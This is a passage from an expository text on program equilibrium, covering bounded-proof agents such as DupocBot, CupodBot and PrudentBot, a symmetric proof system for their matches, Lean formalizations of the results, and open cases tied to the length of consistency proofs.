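The theorem does not specify how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for two FairBots as an open problem. Trying every string in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the search order. If the proof of cooperation is the first string that both programs try, they finish in a fraction of a second, but someone has to find the proof beforehand.

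Levine also describes a way to cooperate without proofs. Each program runs its opponent's code and responds to the result, but with a small probability it acts without running anything, so two such programs do not simulate each other forever.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot's mirror image *CupodBot*. It cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues conjectured that if the two meet with the same large budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry but saw a gap in it, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program does not swap them inside the proof checker that the program uses.

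Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by designing a proof system, S, in which the two actions are interchangeable. S is PA with two extra constants, c for "cooperate" and d for "defect", and the axiom

(c = 0 ∧ d = 1) ∨ (c = 1 ∧ d = 0).

The axiom does not specify which action is 0 and which is 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any proof in S and swap c and d throughout. The axioms of PA contain neither constant, and the extra axiom still states the same thing with its halves in the other order, which S also counts as an axiom. The result is a proof of the swapped sentence with exactly the same length.
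2. Swapping the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the reverse.
3. When the two play each other, each therefore searches for the swapped version of the other's sentence, with the same budget. Their searches both succeed or both fail.
4. So they choose opposite actions.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 also depends on how programs are named. A sentence about a program has to refer to it by a number, and an ordinary numeral contains neither c nor d, so after the swap it would still refer to the old program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name out of the two constants, so that swapping them turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

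The result holds for every budget, with DupocBot earning 3 and CupodBot earning −1. CupodBot cooperates, but no proof of this fits in DupocBot's budget. The argument is specific to S and would need further work for a theory that treats the two actions differently.

### The Lean formalizations

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Lean, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library of formalized logic. The code has about 159,000 lines and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Language models wrote most of it, but this does not affect the validity of the proofs because Lean's kernel checks each one. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions express what the researchers meant, so a reader still has to do this. Duclaux and colleagues list the ten definitions on which everything else depends. An earlier Lean project by A. M. Berns covers Barasz and colleagues'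 modal agents, but without limits on the length of proofs.

About 96,000 of the lines concern the last assumption made by Critch and colleagues, that the work a theory needs to verify one of its own proofs is proportional to the proof's length. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument uses the bound only for proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and such lengths stay far below k even when raised to the 16th power. The proof that two DupocBots cooperate in S therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption about efficiency.

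### Matches that depend on the length of consistency proofs

Twelve programs can form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of these. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether a program can prove, within its budget, that another program's search has failed.

For example, a program might cooperate with everyone except CupodBot by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and defecting only if it finds one. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k symbols that the program cooperates, and that proof must show that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

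S can always prove that a search for a proof of at most k symbols has failed by checking every candidate, but that proof may be far longer than k symbols. No general method can keep it within k symbols. Consider a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects. Since S is sound, the program finds no such proof and defects. If S could always prove within k symbols that such a search had failed, it could prove that this program defects, and the program would find that proof and cooperate.

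The open matches are related to a consistency problem. Let Con_S(n) be the sentence that no proof in S of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. A proof that some sentence has no proof yields a proof of consistency, even when proof lengths are limited. From a proof that the search for "DupocBot is CupodBot" fails, S can derive Con_S(n) in a few more lines, for some n only slightly below k.

S can prove Con_S(n) for each particular n by a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot finds its proof, then about n symbols are enough at that budget, and both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects against a cooperating opponent.

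The same problem affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to hold for programs with suitable budgets. This is correct for FairBot, but PrudentBot relied on a stronger theory to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues' version of PrudentBot uses S and the same budget k for both its conditions. For large k, it still defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy, depends on the length of these consistency proofs. A much larger budget for the second condition would be enough to check every candidate proof, and would serve the same purpose as the stronger theory in the original PrudentBot.
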